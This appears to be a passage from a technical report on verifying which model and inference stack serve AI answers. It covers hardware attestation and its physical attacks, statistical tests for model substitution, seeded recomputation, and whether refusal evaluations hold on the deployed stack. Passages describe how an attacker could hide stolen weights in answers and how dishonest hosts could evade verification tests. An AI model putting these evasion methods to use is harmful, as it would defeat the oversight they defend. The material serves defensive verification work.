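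De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (2026) followed in September 2026 with a second attack, which needed only brief physical access to a server whose software the attacker already controlled. On Intel TDX, the attack made an altered virtual machine report the measurement of a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the processor can't tell whether it is reading the latest data from protected memory. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that, on AMD SEV-SNP, a dishonest cloud host could forge reports.

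Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigation. AMD did release protections against another physical attack that it described as out of scope, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. When AMD fixes a flaw, users can require a minimum firmware version in the attestation report, as AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* recommends for one such flaw. This check doesn't help against a key stolen from an updated machine.

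De Meulemeester and colleagues disagree with the manufacturers about whether physical attacks are out of scope. Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the machines. They also mention tampering during delivery and government-compelled access.

How much this matters for safety assurance depends on whom the evidence is meant to guard against. A company that wants to catch its own mistakes, or detect an outsider who has broken in over the network, can still get useful evidence from attestation. A regulator who suspects the company itself has a harder problem, because the company or its cloud provider has physical control of the machines. Apple's requirement for two independent chips should help, because forging Intel's report alone would not be enough to fake attestation for the components the requirement covers.

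### Signing and attestation in 2026

Apple's service is the most fully documented of its kind, but other companies offer parts of the same approach. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a product that runs models in a confidential virtual machine and uses an Intel service to check attestation reports. Google Cloud gives developers software that encrypts a prompt so that only an attested inference server can read it. Meta uses confidential computing for WhatsApp, as the research on attested TLS shows.

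Among the largest AI developers, attestation for ordinary chat services is still mostly a plan. A forecast on the forum LessWrong, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch a private AI cloud by mid-2027.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of standard tools for signing models in April 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped create the format, says Nvidia's NGC catalogue is adopting it. These examples are cloud services and a model catalogue, so they don't show whether the developers of the open-source engines that many operators install sign their releases.

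## Checking from outside which model and stack produced an answer

Attestation works only if the operator cooperates, and it isn't available for most hosted models. An outside checker can instead test the answers, because a different model or a faulty stack usually changes them in measurable ways. The checker can detect smaller changes if, besides the text, they have the weights and random seed, records of the model's internal values, or an exact copy of the stack.

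### Comparing samples from an API

A single answer reveals little about which model and stack produced it, because a model that samples at random gives many different answers to the same prompt. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares sets of answers with a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to the hosted model and to a trusted copy, then calculates whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

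Their measure counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

$$\text{distance}=\bar m_{\text{ref,ref}}+\bar m_{\text{API,API}}-2\,\bar m_{\text{ref,API}}$$

Each *m̄* is the average number of matching positions for one kind of pair: two reference answers, two API answers, or one of each. Suppose the averages are 12, 16 and 11 matches in 50 tokens. The distance is then 12 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 6. If both sets came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and count how often the distance between the two groups is at least 6.

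In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included 8-bit and 4-bit quantization and a watermark hidden in the choice of words. The test was much weaker at distinguishing FP16 from FP32. It also lost power when it compared characters instead of tokens, which is often necessary because many APIs return only text.

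Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024. They accepted either FP32 or FP16 as honest. Even so, 11 of the 31 differed from the weights that Meta had published. Perplexity's versions failed every test, while those from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every one. Testing one task cost less than a dollar. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and that no host saw the results before publication.)

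A failed test doesn't show why the answers differ. Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were, but they also varied less than they should have, which a lower temperature would cause without any change to the weights. This distance is also only a rough guide to quality. On coding problems, it explained about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between versions.

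*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the test less reliable. Its detection rate for quantization of a smaller model was usually close to 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable host, and attributed them to differences between inference frameworks. Such false alarms are to be expected, given how much engines can differ with identical weights.

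### When only some requests go to another model

A dishonest host doesn't have to replace a model completely. It can send one request in ten to a cheaper model and keep most of its answers genuine. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out that only the diverted requests then carry any evidence. If a fraction *ε* of requests goes to the substitute and the tester could recognise every substituted answer, the number of requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one would be

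$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This gives 29 requests for a fraction of 10% and 299 for 1%. Real tests need more requests because many of the substitute's answers look normal.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The tester needs that model's weights but only text from the host. For each answer, the method computes

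$$\text{score}(T)=\frac{\sum_t\,(s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where *s*ₜ is how surprising the model finds the token at position *t*, *H*ₜ is the surprise it would show on average there, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance. An honest host may use an unknown temperature or repetition penalty, which shifts all the scores together. The method therefore first picks the temperature *T* that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the host if this count is higher than honest setups would produce.

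The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 apparently honest hosted versions of two models. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' older test, adapted and calibrated to allow for the same range of honest setups, never detected the substitution. However, the company that ran this comparison was testing its own method, and Gao and colleagues designed theirs for changes that affect every answer.

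Whether the method detects a substitute model can depend on the stack that serves it. In one case, the older Qwen3.6-27B was sold as Qwen3.8-27B. With default sampling settings, the method caught the substitute 69% of the time when its answers came from an outside host and 0% of the time when they came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests didn't help.

Other tests use questions chosen to tell models apart. *KBF* (2026) asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, because models tend to agree on common facts and answer inconsistently about very obscure ones. It detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 hosted models and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where no model had been substituted. With only 16 such comparisons, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

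A host that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) considers this problem for relays, services that forward requests to models run by others. Its method tests each question separately and combines the results so that a strong signal from a few questions is not lost. That helps if the relay recognises some of the questions, but not if it recognises all of them.

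### Differences between hosts of Kimi models

Moonshot AI tests other companies' hosting of its Kimi models for particular faults. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is whether the model calls a tool on the same requests:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*TP* counts requests on which both services called a tool, *FP* those on which only the host did, and *FN* those on which only Moonshot did. The official service doesn't agree perfectly with itself, because the model samples at random. Repeated runs averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The other measure is the share of tool calls in a valid format. These are the results for Kimi K2 0905 on 15 November 2025:

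| Host or engine | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 100% |
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence, NovitaAI | at least 80% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | at least 80% | 99.8% |
| Chutes | at least 80% | 96.7% |
| vLLM, run directly | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang, run directly | at least 80% | 73.1% |
| Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud, Together | at least 80% | 72.0–72.9% |
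| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

The four hosts at 72% to 73% scored almost the same as the open-source engines. They probably lacked the component that restricts which tokens the model can generate in a tool call, which vLLM also lacked. Nebius's version instead made too few tool calls, 644 to Moonshot's 1,274, so its agreement score could not have exceeded 67% even if every call had matched.

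Together passed Gao and colleagues' test on Llama in 2024 but had the lowest format score here. The results don't conflict, because the tests used different models and were a year apart. They do show why a good result for one model is weak evidence about a host's other models.

Moonshot later replaced this test with a broader suite, which it released with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many complaints about low benchmark scores came from wrong sampling settings. The company therefore made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-*p* of 0.95 in thinking mode, but it still found widespread differences between hosts. The new suite checks settings, image processing, tool calls and coding, and includes competition maths problems whose long answers can reveal cache bugs and damage from quantization. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers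 with eight GPUs each.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, so it has an interest in the results. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) cites an independent evaluation by Andon Labs that also favoured the official service for tool calls. Moonshot publishes its code and half the requests from the older test, so others can repeat the work, but a host can also tune its service to the public half. Neither version of the test measures refusals.

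### Recomputing an answer with the same random numbers

A verifier who has the weights and knows the host's random numbers can check each token separately. The Gumbel-Max rule, described earlier, picks the token with the largest sum of logit and random noise:

$$u_i=z_i+T\,g_i$$

Dividing by the temperature *T* gives *z*ᵢ/*T* + *g*ᵢ, which does not change the order of the tokens. The noise *g*ᵢ comes from a random seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it exactly. If the host followed the agreed settings, any remaining difference must come from rounding in the logits.

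The score for a returned token, which Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR, is the amount by which it falls short of the verifier's own choice:

$$\delta=\max_i u_i-u_{\text{returned}}$$

Here is an example with the three words used earlier, at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Seeded noise | Sum | δ if the host returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | −0.30 | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| ball | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
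| car | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.45 |

The verifier expects "ball". If the host returned "cat", slightly different rounding could explain it, because the gap is only 0.05. Rounding could hardly explain "car", which has a gap of 1.45. Without the seed, the verifier would know only that the model picks "car" about 10% of the time, so "car" would look normal.

The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, as in prefill, instead of generating the answer again. Prefill typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding. The verifier caps very large gaps so that one odd token doesn't dominate the average, and gives the maximum value to any token that top-*k* or top-*p* should have removed. It then averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from trusted machines.

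Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated about a million tokens in each of nine setups and measured how well the scores separated faulty setups from honest ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed. Detecting an FP8 cache took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Small faults take more tokens to detect because often more than 95% of the tokens still match.

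The method had more trouble with Qwen3-30B when the honest group included different types of GPU. It could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the probabilities and chose at random between the two most likely options. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps solved both problems, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several versions of the score in parallel.

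A simpler check needs no seed and uses only the average probability the model gives to the returned tokens. But a host can defeat it. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until this average matched the original model's, the simpler check did little better than guessing, while the seeded check still worked.

Many hosts don't let users set the seed or don't disclose how they generate the noise. At temperature zero there is no noise, so anyone with the weights can check the answers today. This check would find an honest mistake, such as a wrong prompt format, but a dishonest host could pass it by serving the genuine model only at temperature zero. Karvonen and colleagues also didn't test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to approve.

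Only the developer can use this method on a model with secret weights. Anthropic could have used it to test directly for the 2025 fault that dropped the most likely token, because a correct verifier would have scored that token far above the one produced. One researcher on the DiFR paper works at Anthropic, but the paper doesn't mention whether the company uses the method.

### Detecting stolen weights and bugs

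*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) applies the same kind of check to the theft of model weights. An attacker who has taken over an inference server could try to smuggle out the weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. To do this, the attacker has to change which tokens the server returns, and the changed tokens don't match the ones the seed would produce.

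In one design, a separate server logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server then recomputes a random sample of the answers, and security staff review large differences from the logged answers. An attacker must not be able to alter the log, control the verification server or predict which answers it will check.

The attacker can still hide information in differences small enough to look like rounding. If the verifier ignored a mismatch completely, one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 could carry about 17 bits. But rounding leaves only one plausible token at most positions. Where it leaves more, there are usually two or three, and the choice between them can carry no more than 1.6 bits.

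On Qwen3-30B, this reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the list of contributions. A million honest tokens would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the higher rate and 100 at the lower.

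The check responds to any deviation, so it also flags bugs, and an operator could use one system for both security and reliability. The check can't detect a fault that the verification server shares, such as a wrong chat template used by both servers.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

When a host and a verifier choose the same token, the text gives no evidence about whether their computations differed. But the model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers, differ slightly even when the tokens match. A host can save a short fingerprint of the activations with each answer, and a verifier with the weights can recompute the activations and check them against the fingerprint.

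TOPLOC, a method from 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, its single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. When they fitted a threshold to each model, TOPLOC detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the activation vector *a* by a random matrix *P* to compress it to a few numbers, and measures

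$$d=\lVert Pa-P\hat a\rVert_2$$

where *â* is the verifier's vector. It detected 4-bit weights with only two tokens, compared with up to 300 for the text-based score.

The amount of extra data depends on how similar the machines are. To detect an FP8 cache in Qwen3-30B almost perfectly, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200 GPUs and 7.25 when the host used an A100. TOPLOC needed 0.56 and 32 bytes in the same two cases.

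Fingerprints show that the model would produce these activations when given this text, but not that it wrote the text. A host could write any answer, run it through the correct model and record valid fingerprints. This wouldn't save the host money, because it would still have to run the full model, but an attacker may want to change answers for other reasons. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining fingerprints with the seeded check.

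A user without a powerful GPU can't recompute activations. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to. The host publishes a commitment, a short code that stops it from changing the recorded activations later. The user then asks for proofs about selected layers, chosen partly by how much they affect the output. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the host's computing time, and checking the proofs took the user 0.12% of the time needed to run the model.

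The cryptography prevents the host from changing its records, but it doesn't establish that the records came from the advertised model. Baser and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the protection against wrong answers as statistical, because it depends on which parts the user asks about.

The spot checks that Jin and colleagues run inside protected hardware let the model's owner keep the weights secret. The method divides the computation into blocks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 blocks are wrong and the user checks ten at random. The chance of finding at least one is

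$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

If only one block is wrong, the chance of detecting it falls to 1%. Spot checks are therefore good at finding persistent faults but are likely to miss a single altered answer. The host must also commit to its results before it learns which blocks the user will check.

### Requiring identical output

If two stacks are identical down to the order in which they add numbers, a verifier can require their outputs to match byte for byte. The EigenAI platform of Ribeiro Alves and colleagues does this by fixing the GPU type and software versions for each request and using batch-invariant kernels.

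The operator publishes each answer in encrypted form with a signed receipt. Anyone can challenge the answer for a limited time. A group of verifiers then decrypts the request inside protected hardware, runs it again and votes on whether the outputs match byte for byte. If at least two-thirds confirm the answer, it stands. Otherwise the operator loses money it deposited in advance, and the verifiers' answer replaces the original. The verifiers fully recompute an answer only after a challenge, so most answers have no overhead beyond that of deterministic inference.

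This catches even a small change that affects the output, but an honest host with a different GPU or a newer driver would also fail. The vote also assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the deposits. If the approved software contains a bug or a bad template, every verifier will reproduce the same wrong answer and accept it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

To produce a zero-knowledge proof, the host translates the model's operations into a large system of equations and proves that it solved them correctly with the committed weights.

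Generating these proofs takes far too long for a chat service. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that takes about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove one token from Llama 2 7B. For Llama 2 13B, zkLLM takes 803 seconds per token for the proof and 986 seconds for the commitments. Newer systems may be faster, but in 2026 Baser and colleagues still put the time at minutes per query.

A proof also covers only the computation that someone translated into equations. If the service builds the wrong prompt before that computation starts, the host can still produce a valid proof that the model answered that prompt.

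### What each method needs and can miss

| Method | What the checker needs | Faults it can catch | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sets of answers (Gao and colleagues) | API access and reference answers | a different model, quantization, fine-tuning | under $1 per task | rare substitutions; honest differences between engines |
| Looking for unlikely answers (*API-TAIL*) | text and weights | another model on about 10% of requests | under $0.16 and 2–8 GPU-minutes | close relatives of the model; FP8 counts as honest |
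| Tests for known faults (Moonshot AI) | API access and an official service | wrong settings, broken tool calls, cache bugs | about 15 hours on 16 GPUs for the full suite | behaviour outside the tests, including refusals |
| Seeded recomputation (Karvonen and colleagues; Rinberg and colleagues) | weights, seed and sampling code | sampling bugs, quantization, altered text | one pass through the model per checked answer | small deviations; faults that both sides share |
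| Activation fingerprints | weights and saved fingerprints | quantization and other changes to the computation | one pass, plus up to about 30 bytes per token | text that the model didn't write |
| Commitments (Baser and colleagues) | commitments and proofs from the host | altered records, some wrong computations | about 1% more host time | parts the user doesn't ask about |
| Identical output (Ribeiro Alves and colleagues) | the exact stack and type of GPU | any change that alters the output | slower deterministic kernels, plus a full rerun if challenged | bugs in the approved stack |
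| Zero-knowledge proofs | a proof from the host | any error in the proved computation | 13–44 minutes per token for the proof | everything outside the proof |

Users of a closed model usually have only the API, so they can't compare its answers with those from trusted weights. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing them with answers collected earlier from the same API. This can reveal an unannounced change, but not a fault already present in the earlier answers.

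### Tolerance for honest drift

Apart from proofs and byte-for-byte comparison, all these methods have to allow for harmless differences. Let *h* be the largest difference between honest stacks and *a* the smallest difference that a harmful change causes. If *a* is larger than *h*, a threshold between them separates honest stacks from harmful changes. Otherwise, any threshold loose enough to accept every honest stack also accepts some harmful changes.

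Jin and colleagues measured both quantities at different precisions. They recomputed activations on a different device to find the honest error, then searched for the smallest activation changes that would alter the model's output. In BF16, many of these harmful changes were within or close to the range of honest error. FP32 reduced the honest error by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which put it well below the smallest harmful change they found, and in FP64 the honest error was negligible.

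An attacker would have to solve an optimisation problem while the user waited for an answer to exploit the gap in BF16. Jin and colleagues consider this difficult but don't rely on that difficulty, and they recommend FP32 as the minimum for checking inference. This is a demanding requirement because production engines normally run in BF16. The gap appeared only for changes to activations. Planting a backdoor in the weights during training required changes far larger than the BF16 error.

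Smaller blocks reduce the honest error because rounding differences build up over fewer layers, but the host has to record and hash more data. Smaller blocks also give an attacker more places to insert a change, and the changes that work are smallest near the end of the model.

An auditor also has to decide which differences to accept as honest. For Qwen3-30B, Karvonen and colleagues found that Hugging Face's library differed from vLLM about as much as an FP8 cache did, even though both libraries ran the model in BF16. They considered this too large to treat as noise and left Hugging Face out of the honest group in their main results. Another auditor could reasonably have included it, and would then have missed the FP8 cache.

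For simplicity, they also suggest that an operator could use an FP8 cache to set the level of acceptable noise. That may be reasonable for checking quality but is risky for safety. In the cache experiments by Xu and colleagues, an FP8 cache alone made one model stop refusing up to 30% of the harmful prompts it refused without it. A host whose model had lost those refusals could still pass the check. An auditor concerned with safety could instead measure how often the model refuses harmful prompts on a stack at the edge of the tolerated range, and tighten the threshold if that rate falls.

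## What a safety evaluation says about the deployed system

The checks in the previous section show whether a service runs the expected model and software. More narrowly, safety evaluators want to know whether a refusal rate measured before release still holds for the service's users.

### The steps of the inference

Suppose evaluators measure a refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts, and a company cites it as evidence about its public service. Write $\hat R(S_{\text{ref}})$ for the measured rate and *R* for the rate that unlimited samples and perfect scoring would give on a stack. The error in the company's claim then has three parts:

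$$R(S_{\text{now}})-\hat R(S_{\text{ref}})=\underbrace{R(S_{\text{ref}})-\hat R(S_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{measurement error}}+\underbrace{R(S_{\text{dep}})-R(S_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{difference between stacks}}+\underbrace{R(S_{\text{now}})-R(S_{\text{dep}})}_{\text{changes since launch}}$$

Testing more prompts on the reference stack reduces only the measurement error. The company's claim depends on four things:

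| What has to be true | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The measured rate is accurate | enough prompts, repeated samples, a check on the judge | evaluators take one answer per prompt, or the judge makes mistakes |
| The service runs the weights and software that the company names | hashes, build records, attestation | someone quantizes the model or changes a setting |
| Both stacks refuse about equally often | tests on the deployed stack, or a bound on the difference | the test leaves out the conditions that trigger a fault |
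| Nothing important has changed since launch | repeated tests, a log of software changes | an update reaches users before anyone tests it |

Engineers in some safety-critical industries write out such arguments in full as safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. A safety case for a deployed model would need evidence for every row of the table. Kadadekar says language-model evaluations usually treat the serving setup as fixed background, which leaves the last three rows without evidence.

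### Testing the stack that serves users

Exact-stack testing means running the safety tests on the deployed software and hardware, with the settings used in production. To apply this to batching, Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at those batch settings, adding ordinary knowledge questions as a control, and reporting rare changes separately from the average. The control questions show whether a software change affects refusals in particular or all answers.

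Kadadekar also checked whether a model's type of safety training predicts how often batching changes its results. The study found no detectable link across 15 models, although a sample that small can't rule one out. An operator therefore can't use the type of safety training as a reason to skip testing a model for batching effects.

A large service usually runs on more than one software stack. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip in 2025, and vLLM publishes a release every two weeks. A tester has to cover each type of machine under realistic load, and send prompts through the public entry point so that the test includes the router and chat template. A safety filter that blocks a harmful answer also hides that the model has stopped refusing, so the operator should also run the same prompts with the filters off.

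Checking an update against stored reference outputs takes less time and compute than repeating the full evaluation. For each prompt, evaluators save the input tokens, the answer, its token probabilities and a label for whether the model refused. After an update, engineers run the prompts again and look for differences. If the input tokens have changed, the cause is probably the template or tokenizer. Changed probabilities can show that a refusal has become less likely before the model stops refusing. If the probability of a refusal's first word falls from 98% to 60%, greedy decoding still picks that word, but sampling at temperature 1 picks a different one 40% of the time instead of 2%. The comparison can miss faults that were already in the stack when the reference outputs were saved, so someone has to check that stack separately.

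In a staged release, a small group gets the new version before everyone else. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Before employees use a model in their daily work, OpenAI replays records of earlier Codex sessions to see how the model tends to behave. It also configures the classifiers that guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons as it does for the public, so internal use comes close to exact-stack testing for those classifiers. A small release can still miss faults that appear only under heavy traffic or on a particular machine, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

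Continuous evaluation sends test prompts to the live service around the clock. If an operator sends 100 an hour, a fault that reaches 0.8% of requests has a 55% chance of affecting at least one of them in a given hour and will almost certainly affect some within a day. Recognising the fault is harder, because one odd answer barely moves an average. Running 24 tests a day at the usual 5% significance level would also produce more than one false alarm a day, on average, in a healthy service, so the operator needs a stricter threshold or an automatic retest.

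OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and discusses the limitations of each.

### How many prompts a test needs

Rarer changes take more prompts to detect, and the earlier formula for spotting substituted answers applies here too. In Kadadekar's hand-checked estimate, batching changed 0.16% of results. At that rate, an evaluation needs about 1,870 different prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. The 100 prompts of JailbreakBench would give a 15% chance. If a change affects one prompt in 10,000, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30,000 prompts. Repeating a small set of prompts many times is a poor substitute because it mostly tests the same few decisions again.

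Even if *n* prompts all give the same result on both stacks, the true rate of change could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 500 prompts, that is 0.6%.

Evaluators can find changes faster with prompts on which the model is close to switching between refusing and complying. When Kadadekar repeated the first batching experiment on an enriched subset of prompts, automatic scoring flagged 1.68% of safety results, up from 0.51%. At those rates, a tester would need about 180 prompts instead of 590. But hand-picked prompts overstate how often results change on ordinary prompts.

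*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) offers some guidance on which prompts to pick. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. An AI judge labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The copyright prompts are easy to use but may reveal little about dangerous requests. A keyword search assigned the categories, so they are approximate.

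Comparing the same prompts one by one also saves work. Suppose a new engine lowers the refusal rate from *R*₁ = 90% to *R*₂ = 89%, because 1.5% of prompts lose their refusal (*b*) and 0.5% gain one (*c*). The variance of the measured difference is

$$\frac{R_1(1-R_1)+R_2(1-R_2)}{n}\;\;\text{for separate samples,}\qquad \frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}\;\;\text{for paired prompts}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting this one-point fall at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 14,700 prompts on each stack if the samples are separate, but only about 1,560 if the same prompts are run on both. Much of the uncertainty in an average comes from which prompts are in the sample. Pairing removes that uncertainty, because a prompt that the model refuses on both stacks adds nothing to the difference. Only prompts whose outcome changes affect the comparison, and a few can be enough to show a difference.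 If the model stops refusing six prompts and starts refusing none, the probability that all six changes would go the same way by chance is about 3%.

Pairing is less effective when the model samples at random. At temperature 1, Larsen found that 12.6% to 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, got different labels across five seeds with the same software. A tester then has to fix the random numbers or take several answers per prompt, and compare the reference stack with itself to measure background variation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding but 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

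### Bounding every score at once

An evaluator may want to carry over many scores to a new engine without measuring each one again. The method of Kulynych and Asoodeh, mentioned earlier for quantized models, does this with token probabilities. Let *Q* be the distribution of answers on the reference stack, *P* the distribution on the deployed stack, and *f* any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer complies with a harmful request. An integral probability boundary is a function *g* that satisfies

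$$\mathbb E_P[f]\le g\big(\mathbb E_Q[f]\big)$$

for every such score, where $\mathbb E$ means the average. A similar function gives a lower limit.

A toy example adapted from the paper shows how much tighter *g* can be than the total variation bound. A model has three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the reference stack and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 on the deployed stack. The total variation distance is 0.3, so under that bound a compliance rate of 2% could rise to 32%. But no answer is more than four times as likely on the deployed stack as on the reference stack, so *g* limits the rate to 8%. The improvement is largest for scores near 0 or 1, where a well-trained model's compliance rate should be.

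To estimate *g*, a tester samples *n* answers on the reference stack and calculates for each one the ratio *L* between its probability on the deployed stack and on the reference stack. After sorting the ratios from highest to lowest, the tester adds them up:

$$g\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)\approx\frac{L_{(1)}+\dots+L_{(k)}}{L_{(1)}+\dots+L_{(n)}}$$

This is the worst case, where the harmful answers are exactly those the deployed stack favours most. The tester needs probabilities from both stacks, but doesn't need to generate new answers on the deployed stack or have a judge score them.

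Kulynych and Asoodeh tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with answers of up to 512 tokens and three sets of harmful requests (200, 200 and 100 prompts). The limits were tight for a move to vLLM and loose for FP8 and 4-bit AWQ. Answer length probably contributes to this difference, because an answer's probability ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If two stacks differ by about 1% on each token, at random in either direction, the probability of a 512-token answer typically changes by a factor of 1.25. If they differ by 10%, the factor is nearly 10. The method can therefore replace some retesting after a change of engine, but a quantized model still needs its own safety test.

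For one serving feature, the paper derives an exact formula. Some services generate *N* answers and return the one that a scoring model ranks highest. If a single answer complies with a harmful request at rate α, the returned answer complies at a rate of at most

$$1-(1-\alpha)^N$$

With α = 2% and ten answers, the limit is 18%. An evaluation that generates only one answer per prompt could therefore badly understate how often such a service complies.

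These limits apply only to the tested prompts, so they don't cover a backdoor whose trigger isn't among them. Outsiders also can't calculate the ratios for a service that hides its token probabilities.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, though companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

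The chapter's text, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, doesn't mention quantization, GPU kernels or inference engines. Several of its general provisions could still cover them:

| Provision | What it asks for | How it could apply to the inference stack |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 2 | risk assessment that considers "other software into which the model may be integrated" and computing resources at inference time | an engine is plausibly such software |
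| External validity | results that predict behaviour outside the test; developers may document how the test environment differs from real use | a comparison of the reference and deployed stacks would fit |
| Reproducibility | consistent results under the same conditions; developers may give the EU's AI Office details of the "computational environment" | the engine, precision and hardware could be among them |
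| Appendix 3.2 | tests that "match the expected use context", with equivalent tools, for example | one could argue that this includes the deployed stack |
| Measure 3.5 | monitoring after release, including in the company's own products | this reaches the deployed stack directly |
| Measure 7.6 | an updated report if the safety justification is "materially undermined" | this depends on the company noticing the problem |

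The Code also requires a new risk assessment before a company releases a deliberate change to a model. Its examples of different model versions are ones with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, but it doesn't specify whether a quantized copy or a new engine counts as a change.

The Code also lets a company skip external evaluation of a version that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, which could exempt a quantized copy. One condition is that the new version scores no higher on capability benchmarks, which a quantized copy will often satisfy. The company must also know of no difference in the model's tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, but it may not know that the copy's refusals have weakened if nobody has tested them. The Code calls for a safety margin to allow for uncertainty, so a cautious company would test anyway.

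External evaluators may get access through an API, on the company's premises or by downloading the weights. Those who use an API usually test something close to the deployed stack. Those who download the weights test the model on a stack they build themselves, so their results, like the company's own, have to carry over to the deployed stack.

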